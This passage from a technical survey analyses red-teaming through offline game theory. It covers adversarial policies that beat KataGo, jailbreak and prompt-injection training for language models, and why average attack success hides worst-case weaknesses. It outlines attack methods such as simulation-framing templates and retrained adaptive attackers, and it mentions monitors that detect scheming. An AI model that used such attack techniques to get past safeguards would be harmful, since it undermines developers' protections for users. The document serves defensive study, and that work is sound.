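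Suppose there are 10 attacks for every 1,000 legitimate requests, and a successful attack does as much harm as h useful answers do good. The table assumes the attacker always uses the most damaging attack the log allows for.

| Policy | Legitimate requests answered | Successful attacks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 − 10h |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, refusing unfamiliar requests | 950 | 1 | 950 − h |

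Between the first two policies, a pessimistic developer would choose refusal whenever h is above 100. If the log had shown that model A resisted the third attack 90% of the time, as it does role-play, the threshold would be 1,000. Because that data is missing, the developer would give up all 1,000 answers at a tenth of the harm that would otherwise justify refusal.

The third policy refuses requests that look unfamiliar, which is possible because the model sees each request before responding. In this example, 5% of legitimate requests look unfamiliar, so it refuses 50 of them. It is the best of the three policies for any h between about 6 and 950, provided that the unrecorded attack also looks unfamiliar. It may not, since many of the attacks that Abdelnabi and colleagues collected read like ordinary work emails.

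The same trade-off appears in real models. The models that Ganguli and colleagues found hardest to attack returned the least harmful of many candidate responses, and they tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers. Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off by training a model with and without tasks that penalise unnecessary refusals. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding unnecessary refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
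|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the tasks on unnecessary refusals | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

Without those tasks, the model looked slightly better on robustness and safety, but it refused much more often and was less helpful. A developer who looked only at attack results would have chosen this version.

One remedy is to include legitimate requests in the game. In Liu and colleagues' training method, the defender loses points for refusing a harmless request, and the attacker gains points. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also rewards its defender for helping with benign requests. By the same reasoning, a log must include legitimate requests, especially ones that resemble attacks.

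This remedy complicates Liu and colleagues' safety theorem. They prove it by contradiction, supposing that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker could then send that prompt every time and keep the defender's score at −1. But the defender could switch to refusing everything and score at least 0, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues restrict the game to defenders that don't refuse benign requests and state that the theorem applies unchanged. But this restriction rules out the refuse-everything policy that the proof relies on, so the proof needs another permitted defender that is safe on every prompt. There may be no such defender if a legitimate user and an attacker can send the same text and differ only in their intentions.

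### Objections to the comparison

Language models don't learn each attack separately, so training on role-play attacks might also help against an attack that nobody recorded. In the theory, this corresponds to estimating missing payoffs through shared features, which is reliable only if the features reflect what makes an attack succeed. The later section on language models covers how well this transfer works in experiments.

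Such features may generalise well within one dataset but not to another. Damianakis and Psounis found indirect evidence of this when they used a text-embedding model, which places similar texts close together, to sort attack templates into clusters. Within a benchmark, two templates built with the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time. Across benchmarks, only 0.3% of such pairs did, compared with 15% of random pairs. The clusters apparently reflected each benchmark's wording more than the techniques. The evidence is indirect because an embedding model isn't a chatbot trained to resist attacks.

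Attacks can generalise as well. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that present the interaction as a simulation with its own control panel. Together they worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A log without such a template is missing an attack that can defeat many defenders.

Real attackers also have limited means, and some limits remove columns from the table. For example, an attacker who can only send emails can't edit the system's instructions. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole prior conversation and the exact action to trigger, so they regard their results as an upper bound on what attackers could do with a single message.

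Limits on effort are different, because they make an attack harder to find but not impossible. About 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. Attackers' skill varies too much for these figures to be a forecast, but they show that a low success rate gives little protection against someone who can easily make many attempts.

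Red-teaming isn't strictly zero-sum either. A thief who wants a password gains nothing from making the model rude, and a refusal can disappoint both sides. But a worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's motives. A model that scores at least 0.8 against every available attack will do so whatever the attacker's reason for choosing one. The equilibrium policy may not be the best one to deploy, though. If no attacker wants to do the most damaging thing, the drawbacks of preparing for it may outweigh the benefits.

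A defender needs only a one-sided guarantee, not a full equilibrium. But even that guarantee requires the log to cover every attack against the defender's equilibrium policy, so the unseen column remains a problem. Lowering the target doesn't remove the problem, since a guarantee of resisting 80% of every kind of attack also applies to the kind that nobody recorded.

A developer may have a more modest goal, such as fixing a known weakness. If the attacks are single messages, replaying them on the old and new models can show whether the fix works, without any assumption about unseen attacks. This may be the most urgent thing to know when an attack is already in use.

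## Game-playing programs beaten by unfamiliar opponents

The theorems on missing coverage assume that an unrecorded payoff could take any value unless something links it to recorded ones. A neural network that has learned from millions of games might generalise well enough that such gaps don't matter. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Go, a two-player zero-sum game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them.

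Their target was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which learned by self-play (games against itself) rather than from a fixed log. It could have generated records of any legal position, so its failures don't test the offline theorems, but they do show what can happen when the range of play in training is too narrow. In self-play the opponent is always a copy of the learner, so positions that only a very different opponent would create may rarely come up.

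### An attacker trained against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker started from a random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker that loses every game learns little, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

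The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against this patched version produced the "cyclic" attack. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

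Limited search explains only part of KataGo's losses to the attacker. Search effort is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines before each move. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which already makes it far stronger than humans, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million visits, at which one move can take over an hour.

These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and both sides play each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0.5. At 4,096 visits, KataGo scored about 0.03 against this attacker, so its exploitability is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. At ten million visits, it is at least about 0.22. The true figures may be higher, because a better attacker may exist.

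Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Three defences

Training against a known attacker had already failed to protect against new attackers in simpler games. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) retrained a simulated humanoid against an attacker that had been winning 87% of the time, cutting its win rate to about 10%. New attackers trained against the retrained humanoid then won at least as often as the first attacker had before the retraining.

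KataGo's team tried a mild version of this defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, increasing its total training compute by about half, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

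Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two more ambitious ones:

- **Repeated adversarial training.** In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.
- **A different network.** KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. The researchers replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained the new program from scratch on its own self-play. It won two of three games against professionals.

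| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, cyclic positions added | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more positions added | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
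| KataGo, May 2024, still more positions | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from, which is why they are so high for the transformer, a small program by KataGo's standards. Retraining the original attacker against the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

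Adding positions from an attack to KataGo's training data protected it against that attack, but not against new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The "gift" attack instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then relied on a rule against repeating positions to block the recapture. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic one, but Tseng and colleagues still found another cyclic attack that worked. The win rates in the table can't be read as a trend, because the attackers differ in both training and target.

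The nine rounds gave partial protection. The final version beat every attacker from earlier rounds, and a new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the defence seems to have reduced ordinary playing strength, as the undefended 2022 version beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The defence also needed a lot of compute, because finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

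The transformer result shows that testing against an old attacker can be misleading. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer, which might have suggested that the transformer was nearly immune. After retraining, the attacker won 78%, even though the transformer was using 128 times as much search.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of these losses, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. Adding positions to the training data worked against known attacks, which also suggests that a lack of such positions was part of the problem.

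The defended networks had trained on many rings but still misjudged new variants. In the terms of the theory, the networks' features didn't generalize from one ring to another. An amateur, by contrast, can beat the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring first, and small changes to that group make little difference to a human. The experiments don't show how much a wider range of training play would have helped the networks, because none of them varied that range while holding everything else constant.

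Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Nobody has shown how large the collection would have to be.

### Evidence since then

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, come closer to the offline setting by training two networks on the same fixed log of one million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, and the other also had three transformer blocks. Both then faced the original cyclic attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring, and played each opening 30 times.

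| Network | Win rate against ordinary KataGo networks | Loss rate against the cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 53.6% | 70.4% |
| Mixed | 60.9% | 23.9% |

The log was the same, so the difference must come from the network. Coverage alone therefore doesn't determine how well a program withstands an unfamiliar attack. But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against the mixed network. Retraining raised the attacker's win rate against the pure transformer from 2.5% to 78%, so it would be rash to call the mixed network robust.

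KataGo has since begun switching to transformer networks, which its training site announced in July 2026 and described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Self-play began moving to them in late August. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they measure strength against familiar opponents, not exploitability.

Some top players believe the weakness persists. Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He was speaking on a livestream, not reporting a test of a particular version.

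The pattern also appears outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a defence called PATROL in the video game StarCraft II. PATROL was effective with one defending and one attacking agent, but its performance collapsed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show whether the number of attackers or the retraining mattered more.

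*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained six defences and 432 attackers. The attackers all used the same attack method with different settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against each defence, about 22, had little overlap with the strongest against the others. Testing a defence only with attackers chosen for their success against another would therefore have made it look safer than it was. The parallel with Go is loose, because these attackers tamper with what a program observes instead of playing against it.

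### Programs that learned from fixed logs

The best-known papers on learning large competitive games offline report how often the program wins. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), from Google DeepMind and the University of Virginia, used a log of human StarCraft II games, drawn from millions that the game's publisher had released. Its best program won 90% of games against an earlier one that copied human play. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) also evaluates offline learning by comparing it with human players.

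Such results show that human logs can contain enough data to learn strong play against ordinary opponents. They don't show whether an adversary could exploit the learned policy, just as KataGo's record against professionals didn't. They also can't separate the effect of gaps in the log from that of the network or the learning method.

The learning method can fail even if the log has no gaps. Chen and colleagues, who developed offline fictitious self-play, point out that *AlphaStar Unplugged* and similar benchmarks apply single-player methods to games. These methods search for the best response to the opponents in the log. In Cui and Du's small game, a2 is the best response whenever the attacker plays b1 in fewer than half the rounds. A learner with a million records of every joint action would still choose a2 if b1 made up 49% of the attacks, and an attacker who always played b1 would reduce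 its payoff to 0. More coverage wouldn't help this learner, because it optimizes against the logged mix of attacks instead of the worst case.

In small games, researchers can measure exploitability directly. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* measures it with NashConv, which for two-player zero-sum games is the duality gap. The paper builds logs from expert play, play by programs still learning, random play and mixtures of these. It trains a network on each log to predict the next state, the payoffs and the legal actions, then runs standard equilibrium-finding algorithms using the network as a simulator.

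The best way to use a log depends on the kind of play it contains. Copying works well when the log contains only equilibrium play, but a simulator trained on that log has few examples of departures from equilibrium and may predict them badly. Random play gives the simulator a much wider range of situations, but copying it produces a random player. Because the learner may not know who produced the log, the method combines a copied policy with one computed in the simulator.

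They report that their method did better than single-player offline learning, which produced highly exploitable policies. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the single-player methods also treat the opponent as fixed. Comparing expert logs with random ones doesn't isolate it either, because the logs differ in quality of play as well as in the range of situations they cover.

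Chen and colleagues' method deals with the fixed opponent by reweighting the log. If the logged opponent bluffed in 10% of hands, the learner can practise against one who bluffs in half of them by counting each hand with a bluff five times and every other hand 0.56 times. If the logged opponent never bluffed, no weighting can produce a bluff, so gaps in the log still limit which opponents the learner can practise against.

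In the small poker game Leduc Hold'em, this method approached equilibrium when the log covered every situation and action. With partial logs, it still reduced exploitability, but without the same assurance of approaching equilibrium. Because the game and method were the same in both cases, this comparison is more direct evidence that coverage matters than the Go experiments are.

The cleanest evidence is the calculation mentioned earlier, in which policies that were near equilibrium for the moves in partial Leduc logs were highly exploitable in the full game. The missing moves caused this result, not weak search or a small network. But Leduc is a tiny game, and a table of its situations cannot generalise from one to another.

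## Language models trained on fixed sets of attacks

A language model that learns to resist one attack may also resist similar ones, unlike a policy stored as a table of poker situations. In studies of defences from 2025 and 2026, training on recorded attacks usually helped against unrecorded ones too, but attackers who adapted to the trained model still found some that worked.

### Stored attacks compared with regenerated ones

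*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) has the cleanest comparison, though it doesn't involve a language model. Rivas and Frank trained two simple programs to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An attacker could slightly change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

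The paper is mainly about fairness, but an appendix compares two ways of training against these attacks. One used the original records plus ten attacked copies, which the researchers generated in advance against a frozen model. The other regenerated the attacks throughout training, so they always targeted the current version of the model. The researchers then ran new attacks on each trained model, changing each field by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows how many of each model's correct predictions became wrong, and includes models trained without attacks for comparison.

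| Program | Attacks in training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 3.7% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | Stored | 15.4% | 32.2% | 46.8% |
| Logistic regression | Regenerated | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Small neural network | None | 5.3% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| Small neural network | Stored | 46.0% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| Small neural network | Regenerated | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |

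Training on stored attacks was worse than not training on attacks at all. For the neural network, this did not show up in accuracy on ordinary records, which was 78.6% after training on stored attacks and 77.5% after training on regenerated ones.

Rivas and Frank don't explain why stored attacks did harm, but the attacks probably created false clues. A field may have nothing to do with income, yet by chance get a small positive weight in the frozen model. The attack then lowers this field for high earners and raises it for low earners. In the stored copies, a low value now predicts a high income, so a program trained on them learns a negative weight. A new attacker only has to push the field the other way. Regenerated attacks change direction as soon as the weight does, so the false clue doesn't last. The program trained on stored attacks has in effect learned a best response to one fixed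 attacker, and such a response can be highly exploitable.

This evidence is limited to one dataset and one attack method. Only averages are available for the stored attacks, so the variation between runs is unknown. These attacks all targeted the same frozen model. Sets of attacks on language models are usually more varied, and the result doesn't show how well training on them would work.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with the language model Qwen2.5-14B. They trained one version on a fixed set of attacks and another against an attacker that learned alongside it. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful response on four public tests.

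| Test | Original model | Static attacks | Changing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% |

Training on static attacks did help on these tests, though less than training on changing ones. The version trained on static attacks soon became almost perfectly harmless against those attacks, but this poorly predicted its results on these tests. When the researchers added ordinary conversations to both versions' training, the advantage of changing attacks shrank. It disappeared on DAN, where the rates were 10.4% and 10.6%.

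Part of the advantage may come from the amount of training, since the version with changing attacks saw about 50% more examples. The four tests are also fixed. Liu and colleagues tried three adaptive attack methods, but only on the original models and those trained against changing attacks. The most successful method still worked against the trained 14B model 66% of the time, compared with 76% before training. *GPT-Red* (2026), a larger project that also trains attackers and defenders together, reports better robustness on held-out tests.

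### OpenAI's IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues used regenerated attacks to train GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions to follow when they conflict. For example, a user can't override a rule set by the application's developer, and text from a web page can't override the user.

The researchers then tested the model on attacks and tasks that it hadn't seen in training. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the improvement was uneven:

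| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, user against developer | 76% | 91% |
| Conversations with system–user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
| Conversations with system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

Most of these tasks differ from the training tasks, and many need a language model to grade them, whereas simple programs graded the training tasks. The improvement is therefore good evidence of generalisation. The model also became slightly worse in ordinary use, with its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%.

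Guo and colleagues also recruited 127 remote workers to attack the models and revise their attempts. Each trial paired one worker with one model and one of 19 types of task. For most combinations of model and task, the workers who succeeded shared a $510 bounty, which gave workers a reason to persist with the harder combinations.

| Model | Trials | Average attempts per trial | Successful trials |
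|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The output monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each response for violations. Training cut the workers' success rate by about two-thirds even though they tried harder, so its benefits weren't limited to fixed tests.

An automated attacker made more progress. Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train the attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate kept rising during training, though more slowly when the monitor was in place.

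The study did not include a version of the model trained on the same tasks with stored attacks, so it shows that training against regenerated attacks generalises, but not how much regenerating the attacks contributed.

### Training on an archive of varied attacks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, come closer to the problem of learning from a log. Their method, RETA, protects AI agents against prompt injection. It has two stages:

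1. An attacker model learns to attack a frozen, undefended agent. It earns a reward for success and another for using a strategy that earlier attacks don't explain well. The researchers store every successful attack.
2. The defender trains on this archive. It earns rewards for ignoring the planted instruction, for finishing the user's task and for checking in its reasoning that each action serves that task.

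The archive doesn't change in response to the defender, so it is a fixed attack set, though an unusually varied one. He and colleagues tested the defender on five families of fixed attacks held out of training, and on six adaptive methods that revise an attack after seeing how the defender responds. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The adaptive column shows results for the adaptive method that did best against RETA.

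| Training | Success of held-out fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed templates only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Archive of successful attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Training on a fixed set of attacks can substantially protect a model against attackers who adapt. The set of templates barely helped, but the archive cut adaptive attackers' success by more than two-thirds. Adding the reasoning checks and the combined rewards cut the remaining success by more than half, so the protection did not come from the logged attacks alone.

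He and colleagues ran the adaptive tests on only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks, because each adaptive test requires a long search. The 7.5% figure therefore represents three successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%. They also chose cases in which the undefended agent was already vulnerable, so the two columns can't be compared directly, but training methods can be compared fairly within each column.

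In several of the remaining failures, the defender identified the planted instruction as untrusted in its reasoning but carried it out anyway. These failures had little to do with missing attacks, so adding more attacks to the archive might not prevent them. He et al. suggest rewarding each step, because their method judges only the completed task.

### Variety against volume

Records of new kinds of attack can fill gaps that more records of known attacks can't. Suppose there are two attack strategies, each with its own feature. Under Zhong and colleagues' uncertainty measure, 10,000 records of one strategy leave uncertainty about the other at 1, the maximum. With only 50 records of each, uncertainty is about 0.14 for each strategy and for an attack that mixes them equally.

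It is less clear whether variety matters this much for language models. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of attack styles in the training data from one to twelve and tested four models on other styles and topics. More variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the amount of data mattered more. Training on all the data reduced the attack success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points, and for most models the first 2,000 examples produced most of this reduction.

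Adding data also made some models refuse more harmless requests. After 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the harmless requests in one test and 70% in a harder one. Qwen-2.5-72B showed no such increase even after 100,000 examples.

Other studies give more weight to variety. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested variety more directly by keeping the harmful requests in the training data and their number the same, and changing only the tactics used to disguise them. Llama-3.1-8B became safest when it trained on a mixture of tactics instead of a single one.

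*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found that 500 examples were enough for strong robustness. A model trained on 63,000 examples from one source was less resistant to two unseen attack methods than one trained on a more varied set of 80,000. The two sets differed in both size and variety, but if 500 examples are enough, the extra 17,000 probably mattered less than the variety.

He and colleagues' evidence for their variety reward is weaker than it first appears. They divided the attacker's training into five phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each, and tested each defender on a held-out family of attacks. With the reward, these held-out attacks' success rate fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%, so the final results differ by only five percentage points despite the opposite trends.

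One possible reason for the disagreement is that the number of named styles is a poor measure of variety. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that new attacks often recombine strategies from old ones. Twelve styles might therefore contain only a few distinct strategies, and a thirteenth might add no new ones. Some of the training and test styles in the study by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also came from the same source, so a narrow training set may have been enough for the test. If this explanation is right, counting the strategies in a log would be more useful to a developer than counting the attacks or named styles.

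*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studied separate models that watch for unsafe behaviour. Training them on more kinds of failure consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. But for some other unfamiliar kinds of failure, it made no difference or made detection worse.

### Average success and the worst case

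Most of the results above are average success rates. If d_log(b) is the share of attack b in the test log and s(b) is the probability that it succeeds, a static test estimates

average success = the sum of d_log(b) · s(b) over all attacks b.

An attacker who can choose freely will use the attack b with the highest success rate s(b), regardless of its share of the log. If the best possible defender could resist every attack, the trained defender's exploitability equals this highest success rate.

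The coverage ratio connects the two quantities. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so for each attack in the log,

s(b) ≤ average success / d_log(b).

The factor 1/d_log(b) is the coverage ratio for an attacker who always uses b. If the average success rate over the log is 1%, an attack that makes up a fifth of the log can succeed at most 5% of the time. But if the log contains 1,000 equally common attacks, the limit for each is 1,000%, which rules nothing out. Ten of them could succeed every time and the average would still be 1%. The average places no limit on the success rate of an attack missing from the log.

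A defender with a better average can therefore have a much worse weakness:

| | Share of test log | Success against defender P | Success against defender Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common attack | 98% | 1% | 4% |
| Rare attack | 2% | 90% | 5% |
| Average | | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Worst case | | 90% | 5% |

He and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a pilot experiment. They added attacks from an attacker rewarded only for success, and most of these attacks used just two templates. Training on them lowered the average success rate of the five held-out families from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

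The six adaptive methods had an average success rate of 2.9% against RETA on Qwen3-4B, or seven successes in 240 tests. But an attacker who could try all six methods on every case would succeed in between three and seven of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%.

In the human trial of IH-Challenge, about 14 workers attacked the trained model on each type of task. If each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one of the 14 would succeed 82% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some types of task were harder than others. Still, an 11.7% success rate per worker is too high for a developer who needs every worker to fail.

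Static tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods, ACT and BCT. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better on static tests, but an attacker trained against each defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. Similarly, adding safeguards such as Guo and colleagues' monitor to the trained model brought little benefit on static tests relative to the capability lost, but the monitor helped against both human and automated attackers who adapted.

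A low attack success rate may not be due to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, found that its static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence tested on that model would appear to work. The adapted attacks regained a meaningful success rate against most defences that did suppress the static attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes two earlier evaluations in which adaptive attacks defeated all the published defences tested, eight in one and twelve in the other.

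Despite these failures, the training helped. In the ACT study, attackers trained against the undefended models succeeded almost every time, so even a 57.4% success rate was an improvement. RETA and IH-Challenge also reduced the success of adaptive attackers by more than half. Generalisation can make working attacks rarer and harder to find, which matters when attackers have limited time or a monitor can detect repeated attempts. It offers much less protection if one success is enough and the attacker can keep trying, or can share a working attack with others.

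An adaptive test cannot establish that a model is robust either, because a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, reports an automated attack search that failed against its model. The search received no signal to distinguish promising attacks from hopeless ones, so the paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against static attacks.

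## Checking a log for gaps and choosing what to record next

A developer with a log and a trained defender can find some gaps in the log by counting records, but also needs payoffs to bound how exploitable the defender could be. The most useful records to add depend on which policy the developer is considering.

### Looking for gaps

The unilateral coefficient C* is no use as a practical check, because it depends on the unknown equilibrium and on the distribution behind the log. In their work on the strategy-wise bonus, Cui and Du also define an empirical version, which applies to any candidate policy pair and uses the records actually in the log:

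Ĉ = the largest value of d_departure(s, a, b) / ( n(s, a, b) / n ).

Here n(s, a, b) is the number of records of a situation, n is the number of logged games, and d_departure is the probability that the situation occurs when one player departs from the candidate pair. Checking a defender alone requires considering only the attacker's departures.

In a one-step game, this takes only arithmetic. Suppose the candidate defender plays a1 80% of the time and a2 20% of the time, and the log has 1,000 records:

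| Records | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| a2 | 300 | 195 | 5 |
| Largest ratio if the attacker always plays this | 2 | 10 | 40 |

Against an attacker who always plays b3, the pair (a1, b3) comes up in 80% of rounds but makes up only 2% of the log, which gives the ratio of 40. For this defender, the log covers b3 least well.

In longer games, d_departure also includes the probability of reaching state s. That depends on the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The developer must know them to compute d_departure exactly. Cui and Du use both coefficients in their analysis, but their algorithm doesn't require either value.

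Estimating the transitions from the log brings back the original problem. Suppose a joint action leads to a rare state 1% of the time, and the log has 50 records of that action. There is a 61% chance that none of them includes the rare state. The developer would then estimate the probability of reaching it as zero and find no gap there, although the true coefficient is infinite. More records of the joint action reduce this risk. After 300 records without a particular next state, the developer can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 1%.

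A developer can also notice a count of zero only if they have a list of what to count. The rules of a board game provide such a list, but in red-teaming the developer has to rely on a list of known tactics, so the counts won't show that an unlisted tactic is missing from the log.

In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) consider it generally infeasible even to verify an equilibrium of a large game from a log. They look for gaps indirectly, by training several neural networks on the same log to predict the game. Where the networks' payoff predictions differ widely, the log probably contains too little information. Their method penalises policies for entering such situations. In some training games, a policy's only reward is for keeping a randomly acting opponent in situations where the networks agree. This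 favours policies for which the log covers the opponent's possible replies well.

In tests on a bargaining game, with logs of 500 to 2,000 games, the method tended to find policies that players had less to gain by abandoning than those found by earlier offline methods. But agreement between networks doesn't prove that the data is sufficient. For example, additive models of Cui and Du's small game would all give the same wrong value for the missing payoff.

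### Bounding a given policy's exploitability

With one player, the log has to cover only the path of the policy being evaluated, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. But to measure a defender's exploitability, the log has to cover the defender's policy against every attack, unless something else limits the damage from attacks missing from the log.

The low and high tables from pessimistic learning give a bound for any defender policy, not just the learned one. The developer finds the policy's worst payoff in the low table and subtracts it from the value of the high table. For the worked example with 601 records, whose high table has a value of 0.62, this gives:

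| Defender's policy | Worst payoff in the low table | Bound on exploitability | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0 |
| a1 or a2, equally often | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The bound for a2 is high because the log has only one record of a2 against b2. From this log alone, the developer can't tell whether a2 is really that exploitable or just poorly tested. BCEL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, therefore minimises an upper bound on the gap.

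Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, estimate a policy pair's duality gap, which they call exploitability. For each player, they estimate the payoff against every opponent policy in a chosen class and take the lowest estimate. They then combine the two results.

Each payoff estimate combines a fitted model with a correction from the records. In a one-step game, it is

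predicted payoff + average over all records of w · (recorded payoff − predicted payoff),

where w is the probability that the policies under evaluation choose the recorded joint action, divided by the probability that the logged players chose it. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for a joint action that really earns 0.4. The logged players chose it 10% of the time, and the policies under evaluation always choose it, so w is 10. The correction averages 10 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.2, which brings the estimate to 0.4.

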